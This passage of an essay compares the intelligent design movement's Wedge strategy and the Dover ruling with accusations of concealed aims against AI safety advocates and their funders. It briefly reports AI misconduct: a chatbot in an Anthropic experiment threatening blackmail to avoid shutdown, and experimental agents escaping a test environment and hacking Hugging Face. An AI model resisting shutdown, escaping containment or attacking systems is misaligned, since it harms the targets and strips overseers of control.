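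The main decline came after 2012. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* linked the long-term change to the country becoming less religious. That is also a correlation, but it is a more plausible explanation than a court ruling that had no visible effect for six years and then a large one. Education and politics divide opinion far more sharply than the Dover case did. In 2024, 49% of adults with no education beyond high school chose recent creation, compared with 26% of college graduates. The figure was 55% among Republicans and 24% among Democrats.

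Gallup's question does not measure support for intelligent design. Behe accepts that living things share ancestors, so he might well choose the second statement, and so might Kenneth Miller, who testified against him. A July 2026 poll by Research Co. (2026) found that 29% of Americans thought God had definitely created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, and another 10% thought he probably had. The poll offered different answers from Gallup's, so its result cannot be added to Gallup's series.

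Teaching changed more than public opinion did. The political scientists Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer surveyed public high-school biology teachers across the country in 2007, and Plutzer repeated the survey in 2019 with two colleagues from NCSE. The share who stressed the scientific consensus on evolution and gave creationism no credence rose from 51% to 67%. The share who presented both as scientifically credible fell from 23% to 12%. New teachers accounted for some of the improvement, but those already teaching before the Dover ruling had also changed what they taught.

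Both surveys came after Jones's ruling, so they can't show whether it caused the change. By 2019, many states had also adopted new science standards that made evolution a core topic. The best evidence for an effect in classrooms is anecdotal. Lee Meadows, who trained science teachers in Birmingham, Alabama, told Baker that treating the ruling as settled law had spared them arguments about whether to include intelligent design and let them work instead on teaching evolution without offending students' families. Meadows now worries about what will happen if the courts overturn the precedents.

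### The targets and the outcomes

The Wedge Document lets readers judge the movement by its own goals. When the Discovery Institute republished it in 2004, the staff added a note that the five-year plan was out of date, and that "many of its goals were reached or exceeded, but some were not." They did not specify which goals had been met. In 2014 Josh Rosenau of the National Center for Science Education went through the targets one by one and concluded, a little too harshly, that the institute had achieved essentially none of them.

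| Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty books on design and its cultural implications | 2003 | Disputed. Rosenau thought the total depended on stretching "cultural implications" |
| One hundred articles by the center's fellows | 2003 | About 75 on the institute's own list in 2014; about 329 by Luskin's count in 2025 |
| Ten states teaching design theory | 2003 | None |
| Polls moving the center's way on sexuality, abortion and belief in God | 2003 | By 2014, more support for same-sex marriage, stable views on abortion, less belief in God |
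| Design as the dominant perspective in science | About 2018 | Not reached. Luskin said "of course not" when he raised the idea that it was the majority view |

The drafters set a target of one hundred "scientific, academic and technical articles by our fellows" but did not require them to be about design. The center may therefore have met the target early, since its fellows already published in philosophy, theology and biochemistry journals. Rosenau counted only articles about intelligent design, and thought most of those on the institute's list had appeared in journals without much credibility or did not mean what the institute claimed. Luskin's larger figure shows that supporters have kept writing, but it is little evidence of whether other biologists use the work.

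The plan clearly missed its target of having ten states "include design theory", since none did. The institute had stopped asking for this by 2004, when it opposed the Dover policy. Louisiana and Tennessee passed laws that the institute welcomed, but neither law requires teachers to mention a designer.

### The movement after twenty years

Luskin calls the Dover ruling a "speed bump." William Dembski, who says the board's lawyers dropped him as an expert witness, argues in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Twenty Years On* (2026) that losing helped, because it made supporters separate their research from school policy and put more effort into the research. He cites his own papers in engineering journals, summer seminars for students, and conferences that bring engineers and biologists together. He had made a similar argument before the ruling, writing during the trial that a defeat might be good for the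 movement. But he also wrote then that intelligent design had "a long way to go" as a scientific program, and the activities he lists do not show how much progress it has made since.

Luskin also says that universities pushed out supporters of intelligent design after the ruling, sometimes citing it as justification, and that the institute advises sympathetic scientists to avoid drawing attention to themselves. He says it funds some research that it will not discuss publicly, to protect the researchers' careers. If he is right, outsiders have an incomplete picture of the program. But they cannot credit it for results they are not allowed to see, and the secrecy is awkward for an organization whose critics have accused it of hiding things since 1999.

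The institute has become more open about God. Stephen Meyer, who directs its center, published *Return of the God Hypothesis* in 2021, arguing from physics, cosmology and biology that the designer is God. Braterman took the change as the end of a pretence. Luskin still maintains that biological evidence alone cannot identify the designer, which is consistent with Meyer's argument because Meyer also draws on physics and cosmology. Readers of Meyer's book know where his argument is heading, whereas the parents of Dover's ninth-graders did not know where the case for intelligent design was heading.

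The Discovery Institute has not lacked money. Jerry Coyne, a biologist and persistent critic, wrote in *Has the Discovery Institute changed its mission* (Why Evolution Is True, 2023) that the institute had "failed miserably in its mission" but was still going strong on large donations. Donors who want to defeat materialism may not care much that the Dover school board lost its case.

C. W. Howell's history of the movement, *Designer Science* (2025), argues, in Dembski's summary, that intelligent design failed as science but unintentionally taught a wide public to distrust scientists, including on vaccines and the climate. Dembski found the thesis interesting but self-serving, since a historian needs some reason to write a long book about a failure. The science education acts put evolution and global warming in the same sentence, which fits Howell's account. But conservatives had other reasons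 to doubt climate science, and adding it to a bill may have been a way to exploit existing distrust.

Howell's book also shows how errors in the ruling have spread. Luskin (2026) complained in a letter to the publisher that Howell had quoted Behe as confessing on the witness stand that the plausibility of intelligent design "depends upon the extent to which one believes in the existence of God." Jones wrote those words, adapting them from a draft by the parents' lawyers, to summarise an article by Behe, not his testimony. In the article, Behe said that in his experience doubt about God did affect the plausibility of the argument, and that people who deny God's existence find the argument "much less plausible." On the stand, he said that people often judge theories by their wider implications, but that scientists should try not to.

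Luskin is right that the quotation is false. His complaint about Jones's summary is weaker, because Behe had linked the plausibility of the argument for intelligent design to belief in God in almost those terms. But Jones's word "depends" suggests that the argument needs God as a premise, whereas Behe wrote in the same article that it rested "exclusively on empirical evidence." Jones had also misquoted the Wedge Document. Neither mistake changes the result of the case, but both have given the institute accurate complaints about its critics.

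### Why it failed in schools

The leak alone explains little, because the movement kept gaining ground with officials for nearly seven years after the Wedge Document appeared online. Ohio adopted its critical-analysis standard in 2002, Dover its policy in 2004 and Kansas its new definition of science in 2005. Shortly before the trial, President George W. Bush said that schools should discuss intelligent design alongside evolution. Anyone advising these officials could have found the document in minutes, so either they had not looked or they did not mind what it said.

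The timing fits the court ruling much better than the exposure of the Wedge Document. Ohio retreated within two months of the ruling and the California district within weeks. Legislators kept the term "intelligent design" out of their bills because it had become a legal risk, and they still did so in West Virginia in 2024, two years after the Supreme Court had dropped the Lemon test. Almost none of these officials were in Jones's district, so the ruling influenced them mainly through fear of a similar lawsuit. The document was part of the evidence behind the ruling but did not decide it.

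The movement ran into the legal bar because it went to the schools before it had scientific results. The lack of results had not kept creation science out of Arkansas's law in 1981 or intelligent design out of Dover's biology course, and it took a lawsuit to remove each. But *Edwards* had left room for teaching alternative scientific theories for a genuine educational purpose. If the center had produced the research promised in Phase I, Dover's science teachers might not have refused to read the statement, and a board could have given a secular reason that a judge would believe.

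Jones's order applied to a school district, so university biology departments were still legally free to hire design theorists. Luskin blames intolerance among academics for how few did, and the ruling may have made some academics bolder in opposing design theorists. But Dembski and Nelson were already telling their own supporters before 2005 that the research was lagging and the theory was incomplete, which the ruling cannot explain.

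## The charge of a hidden agenda against AI safety advocates, 2023 to 2026

Many AI safety advocates had publicly stated their greatest fear before the best-known accusations of a hidden agenda. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signers, who included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

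The statement did not propose a policy, so a person could sign it and want more research, licences for AI developers, or an end to the most advanced work. Signers also did not have to repeat the fear when they met with senators. The later disputes were therefore mostly about what advocates told officials and who was paying the advocates.

### The advocates' own quarrel over candour

The bluntest charge of concealment came from two advocates, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they described a line of reasoning they had heard from too many colleagues. Someone thinks it would be best to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He decides that a halt is politically impossible, so he argues for something milder and keeps quiet about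 his real view so that people will take the proposal seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying if it predictably left listeners with false beliefs, even when every statement was true.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more powerful models but promises to add safeguards, or pause, if tests reveal particular dangers. They wrote that many safety advocates praised these policies much more loudly than they admitted wanting a halt. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that a halt was a minority view even among those who worried about AI. They challenged anyone who privately wanted a halt to say so publicly in writing.

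Outsiders can't check how common this was, because Leahy and Alfour mostly reported private conversations without naming the people involved. They did name Paul Christiano, a researcher associated with the scaling policies, and accused him of "the loudest silence," though silence does not show what he believed.

A reader replied that "lie" was the wrong word and that people may honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can ask for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. On this view, the campaigner is dishonest only if he hides the $20 preference elsewhere. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the post's two writers complained about readers who insisted that omissions are not lies. One such reader had argued that the truth and "the whole truth" must be different because witnesses swear to tell both. They are different, but the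 oath includes "the whole truth" because a witness can mislead a jury with true statements.

The wage example is a good defence of ordinary bargaining. It works less well if the legislator never hears about the $20, because she may think $15 would settle the matter.

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he made a similar complaint about Washington. He described a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

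Soares also criticised friends who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and report on them. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to write openly about extinction. One drafter thought the veto proved Soares wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for routine regulation of a new industry. He asked why its supporters were requesting annual reports if they really expected everyone to die. He thought listeners could sense the mismatch and found it "fishy."

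As evidence, Soares quoted Ted Cruz warning that regulation would help China and J. D. Vance warning that it would protect established companies. Those remarks show that the two politicians weren't thinking about extinction, but not that either suspected a hidden motive. Soares admitted that the bill's history fitted both his view and his friend's.

Soares had better evidence that officials would listen to a blunt warning. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public.

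The comments on Soares's essay include a fuller defence of moderation. One commenter argued that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and asked who would have switched to supporting it. He also thought Washington had become more receptive because AI had improved, not because advocates had become braver. Soares recalled that he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to do more good for the debate.

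Another commenter put the danger nearer 25% than 90% and thought that many ways of stopping AI could make things worse. He compared demanding only that AI be stopped to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's rule without settling what would replace it. Someone with that view who supports a milder policy is not hiding a stronger one. Someone replied that such people often fail to mention that they would stop AI if they could do it well. A participant agreed and admitted to sometimes making that mistake.

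That admission is useful because Leahy, Alfour and Soares all had a reason to exaggerate the problem. They wanted a halt, and the moderates were getting in their way. The admission shows that at least some advocates did tell outsiders less than they believed. Advocates were also discussing this on public websites, where any congressional aide could read it.

### Donor-funded advisers in Washington

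Journalists focused more on the money. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI each had a Horizon fellow in their office.

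Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019. Experts at both institutions testified to Congress about long-term dangers from AI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the advisers talked too much about extinction, which would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Her objection was nearly the opposite of Leahy and Alfour's. Other critics complained that lawmakers might not know who was behind the advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy for the White House, called the arrangement "all kind of hidden." David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where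 the fellows came from.

Spokesmen for Open Philanthropy and Horizon answered that neither group chose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Horizon's director added that it did not direct fellows to particular offices or use them to pursue policy goals. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks." In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview. Considering candidates who shared its interest is in some tension with the denial, but it is much weaker than requiring them to hold a belief.

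Politico established the funding and the placements, partly from Horizon's own website, but the financial motive was an inference. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so Raji worried that government licences for advanced AI would protect those companies from smaller rivals. The foundation's spokesman replied that such rules would burden the largest developers most, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. One of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing that June, which is hard to explain if the network was promoting licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

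The most suggestive document in Politico's reporting was an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and well-known effective altruist, sent a detailed licensing plan to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about forty congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet." RAND confirmed the email and explained that the plan was not yet final.

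Alstott was hiding the draft from the public, but not from the congressional staff he was trying to persuade. By that autumn he had testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and RAND's chief executive had recommended licensing to a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. The email shows him lobbying for a strong measure out of public view, but it does not show him asking for a weak measure as cover for a stronger one.

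Critics soon found other reasons for suspicion, including the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and disputes over the evidence that AI could help people make bioweapons.

### Foreign influence and regulatory capture

In late 2024 Senator Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organizations had broken the law while trying to influence American AI policy. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the centre had lobbied federal officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. In his letter, Cruz called the institute Britain's AI regulator, although it had no power to regulate. He argued that the centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents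 Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of foreign interests to disclose it.

The centre denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*. The conference and lobbying are documented, and Cruz's legal question was on whose behalf the centre had undertaken them. His claim that Europeans were trying to "hamstring" American AI was an inference about their motive. Whether the centre broke the registration law is a separate question from whether it was candid about its views.

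David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," Digital Journal reported. Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to one's own advantage, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law, only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

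That exemption is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because the law would not burden the start-ups that Anthropic was supposedly trying to keep out. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over large rivals if it had already done the work the law required, but a company can benefit from a rule it sincerely supports.

Sacks later widened his target to the donors and organizations that warn about AI, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." According to the *New York Post*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more pledged. Of that, $611 million had gone to political candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organizations. The technology blog Pixel Envy quoted the *Post*'s account in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* and called it deceptive. The larger totals appear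 to include everything the donors support, and Moskovitz's foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also spends heavily on global health.

### Paid videos and unlikely allies

For a decade AI safety donors had concentrated on universities, think tanks and government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that by April 2026 some groups were paying people with large online audiences. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen video creators for eight weeks and required them to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded thirty media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's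 own channel had drawn about 8,000 views in more than a year.

ControlAI's founder said that the public knew too little about the danger and that people now got much of their information from creators. ControlAI made the extinction argument openly in its sponsorships, and one of its paid collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You." Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke at the fellowship, told the creators that he introduced the subject to strangers by saying, "I think we might all die."

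Some sponsored videos left out extinction and covered how fast AI was improving or how existing systems misbehaved. A viewer might not realise that the sponsor had a larger concern. Creators did not always share that concern. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us."

Exaggeration was a more obvious problem than concealment. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," a change based on a detail deep in the research paper, after which it drew ten million views.

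The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. An advocate could respond by explaining extinction better or by campaigning on jobs instead. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter to readers of the online school DeepLearning.AI, objected to the second approach. It expressed respect for people who sincerely feared extinction, but not for organizations that surveyed the public to find whatever message would turn people against AI. This is a reasonable test of moderate framing, since an advocate who picks job losses from poll results is only using the issue.

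Advocates also sought conservative support. The Future of Life Institute won endorsements from figures as different as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader for a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI. In July 2026 Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, started a $15 million project aimed at Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic had publicly announced a donation to the group. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a pro-regulation super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

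Conservative critics saw this outreach as infiltration. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that several staff members at Encode AI, a group promoting state AI laws, had worked for Democrats or left-of-centre organizations, and that a blog post critical of immigration enforcement had been removed from the group's site. Encode's co-director replied that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan newsletter article, called another group, Humans First, a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a conservative cause. If a group that recruits conservatives is concealing where its money comes from, that is worth reporting, but the recruitment itself does not prove a hidden agenda, because conservatives can have their own reasons for wanting limits on AI.

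### Coxon's resignation

By the summer of 2026, some advocates were openly asking for a slowdown. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (9 July 2026) covered an essay that recommended an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade.

Twelve days later OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Independent investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). On 28 July well over a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to develop ways to deliberately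 slow automated AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

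Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior AI developers were generally more worried. Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had criticised for his silence in 2023, wrote that without better methods he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die. OpenAI announced that week that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

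Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or an advertisement for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. A warning that AI might destroy the world does suggest that the product is powerful, but a company seeking investors would hardly want a senior scientist to announce that it had no plan for controlling that product. Sacks called for a pause in the share sale while someone investigated the claims. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received his Anthropic equity, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

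Neither man's belief was secret. Amodei had told Axios the previous year that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, had estimated the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. But the posts shocked millions of people who had not followed these discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had always been transparent about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks." That was accurate, but readers would not learn from "unprecedented risks" that the head of one of the company's research teams saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone.

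Other experts disputed the danger itself. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop." Cruz had warned in 2024 about Europeans trying to hold back American AI, but he now called the risk "scary as hell."

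### The attack on effective altruism

On 14 September President Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax." His administration also criticized the people warning about AI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a wider social media campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

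The following week, a strategy memo from the accusers' side leaked. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that it was circulating in the White House and that its author was one of Trump's political advisers but did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the founders of its network. He described the personal connections between the company and the movement under the heading "The Anthropic knot." He also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, though Curi and Caputo noted that he did not directly link those subjects to Amodei.

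Some of the connections are real. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy and had been her brother's roommate. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists, and an early employee said the movement was "not a theme of the organization." Someone who heard only those denials would underestimate how close the company's founders and first funders had been to the movement.

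The memo's larger claim was that an ideology had produced the alarm about AI. Effective altruists did pay for much of the research and advocacy, which helped the idea spread. But Hinton, Altman and Elon Musk had also expressed serious fears about AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had happened. Whether AI might escape human control depends on the technology, and people's views on other subjects, such as shrimp, have no bearing on it.

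The accusers had interests of their own. The administration feared falling behind China and worried that a slowdown would damage the stock market, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) explained in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of the company's models. Outside the administration, a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous."

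### The charge of a planned campaign

Two conservative publications went beyond questions of ideology and alleged that the alarm about AI was organised. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner on 17 September, Crozier (2026) argued that groups warning about AI had backing from people close to Anthropic. It is fair to question a group's independence when its donors also own part of an AI company. But several early Anthropic investors had been funding AI safety work for years before they invested, so their donations do not show that the groups were working for the company. Moskovitz had said that his investment and his grants had the same purpose.

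The most detailed accusation appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He claimed that effective altruists had exploited the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation.

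Wang documented several connections. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had given the letter organizational support. One of Guidelight's two leaders, Page Hedley, had used the effective altruists' online forum since 2015 and later worked for a charity that had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. The other, Steven Adler, had donated to a political committee that got most of its money from Public First, whose main donor was Anthropic. Wang also reported that two congressmen who had introduced AI bills within two days of the Hugging Face disclosure had both accepted donations from Anthropic.

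These links show that people who already knew one another and already wanted limits on AI acted quickly when they had an opportunity. The letter's organisers acknowledged the nonprofits' part in it, so that part was not secret. The donations are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenSecrets, the database Wang used, groups contributions from a company's employees with those from its political committee. Adler's link to Anthropic ran through two other organizations. Wang also counted Adler's past work at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although that institute exists to promote technological progress.

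The word "premeditated" is the hardest part to support. Advocates had wanted a slowdown before July, as their published essay shows, so they may well have had proposals ready. But they could not have planned for a rival company's agents to break into Hugging Face. To show that the alarm was contrived, Wang would have needed evidence such as messages in which the organisers doubted the danger or arranged Coxon's resignation in advance. He based the connections he described on forum accounts, professional profiles, grant lists and donation records, which are good evidence of who knew whom but can't show what those people privately intended.

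Effective altruists responded by talking more about their movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that their ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that effective altruists could explain them better. He agreed in the article, which eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), that AI safety currently got the most emphasis, but said that global health and development had long received much more money. Others at the October conference in New York stressed the movement's variety. The head of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, thought it was good that effective altruism had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told."

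This was a good answer to the charge of being a cult with a single plan, but it was less useful to a legislator who wanted to know whether the adviser in her office would prefer a much stronger bill. Even a movement without a leader can have a few donors who pay for most of its policy work.

### Polls and the midterm elections

The attacks did not stop Americans from worrying about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In a Politico poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought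 it was developing too slowly.

These results are consistent with the Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk came last among the public's worries, because a person can be concerned about extinction and still worry more about a job. They do not show that the accusations backfired. Nolan and Forlini thought that hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began, but the campaign started only weeks after the Hugging Face attack and within days of Coxon's post, so no poll can separate its effect from the effects of those events. The attack is the most important complication, because it gave people a reason to fear AI without having to trust an advocate. Altman, Amodei and other industry leaders were also calling for slower development by September. Many Americans had already turned against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

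The November midterm elections are just as hard to interpret. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, has received money from AI safety donors, but the article cautiously concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that backed Democrats would have looked successful whatever voters thought about AI.

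## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI safety advocacy and the Wedge strategy. The closest work is *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that likens predictions of AI catastrophe to Christian predictions of the end of the world. It concludes that climate change deserves a higher priority than AI. The essay is about whether such predictions are credible, while the Dover precedent is about whether campaigners disclosed their real goals to their audience.

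Exposure damaged intelligent design in Dover because six conditions held, at least in part. AI safety advocacy meets some of them.

| Condition | Intelligent design in Dover | AI safety advocacy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates kept the goal from the audience they were persuading | Largely, though they published it elsewhere | Some did; others told legislators directly |
| That audience finds the goal disqualifying | Yes, as a matter of law | Some officials do, but no law requires it |
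| The public claim lacks independent support | Yes | No for failures of existing AI systems; partly for extinction |
| Documents tie the goal to leaders | Yes | Yes, mostly ones the leaders published themselves |
| Some body can compel evidence | Yes, and it did | Yes, but it has hardly happened |
| Critics can impute the goal to allies who did not know it | Yes, through the idea the board adopted | Often in politics, seldom with good reason |

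### What the listeners had heard

The Discovery Institute denied having hidden anything. In its 2004 reply, it described a "highly and intentionally public program" and said the Wedge Document made its work's favourable implications for theism known to "potential supporters," but that group did not include Dover's parents and teachers.

AI safety advocates also choose different words for different audiences. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, questions whether talk of catastrophe moves people outside the field. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes the harsher charge that effective altruists recruited people through global poverty while keeping quiet in public about AI. It quotes a 2012 post in which William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote that new members "tend to start off concerned about global poverty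 or animal suffering" and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk.

The sequence MacAskill describes sounds a little like Phillip Johnson's route from doubts about Darwin to faith in Jesus. But Johnson was recommending that route, while MacAskill was describing how people had changed their minds. MacAskill's remark alone doesn't show that anyone planned the sequence.

The larger difference is that some advocates have told legislators their worst fear in writing. In December 2023 the US Senate held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, submitted a statement about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He wrote that if developers built AI smarter than humans before solving this problem, "the most likely outcome" was human extinction. The senators also heard from a critic,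 Omaar (2023) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who began with a section on "fears about god-like AI." In June 2025 Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and a less familiar one towards superintelligence.

ControlAI, the British group that had sponsored a SciShow episode, tried the blunt approach on a larger scale. In September 2024 its staff began telling parliamentarians about the risk of extinction and asking them to support a public statement. By February 2026 more than 100 had supported it, according to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. Of the 140 first briefings the paper describes, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. A campaigner can therefore mention extinction and still win support from elected politicians,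 though those who agree to a meeting may be more receptive than Parliament as a whole.

Connor Leahy, who accused his colleagues of cowardice in 2023, now directs ControlAI's American work. The group's public framing is far from moderate. It has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking US officials to support a ban on developing superintelligence.

These examples do not clear everyone else. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, an earlier account of the British campaign, reported that 80 to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. A legislator who has never visited an effective altruist forum learns nothing from what people post there. Coxon's resignation post shocked millions even though AI researchers had debated the risk openly for years. The Discovery Institute could also point to its website and Johnson's books, but Dover's parents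 learned little from either.

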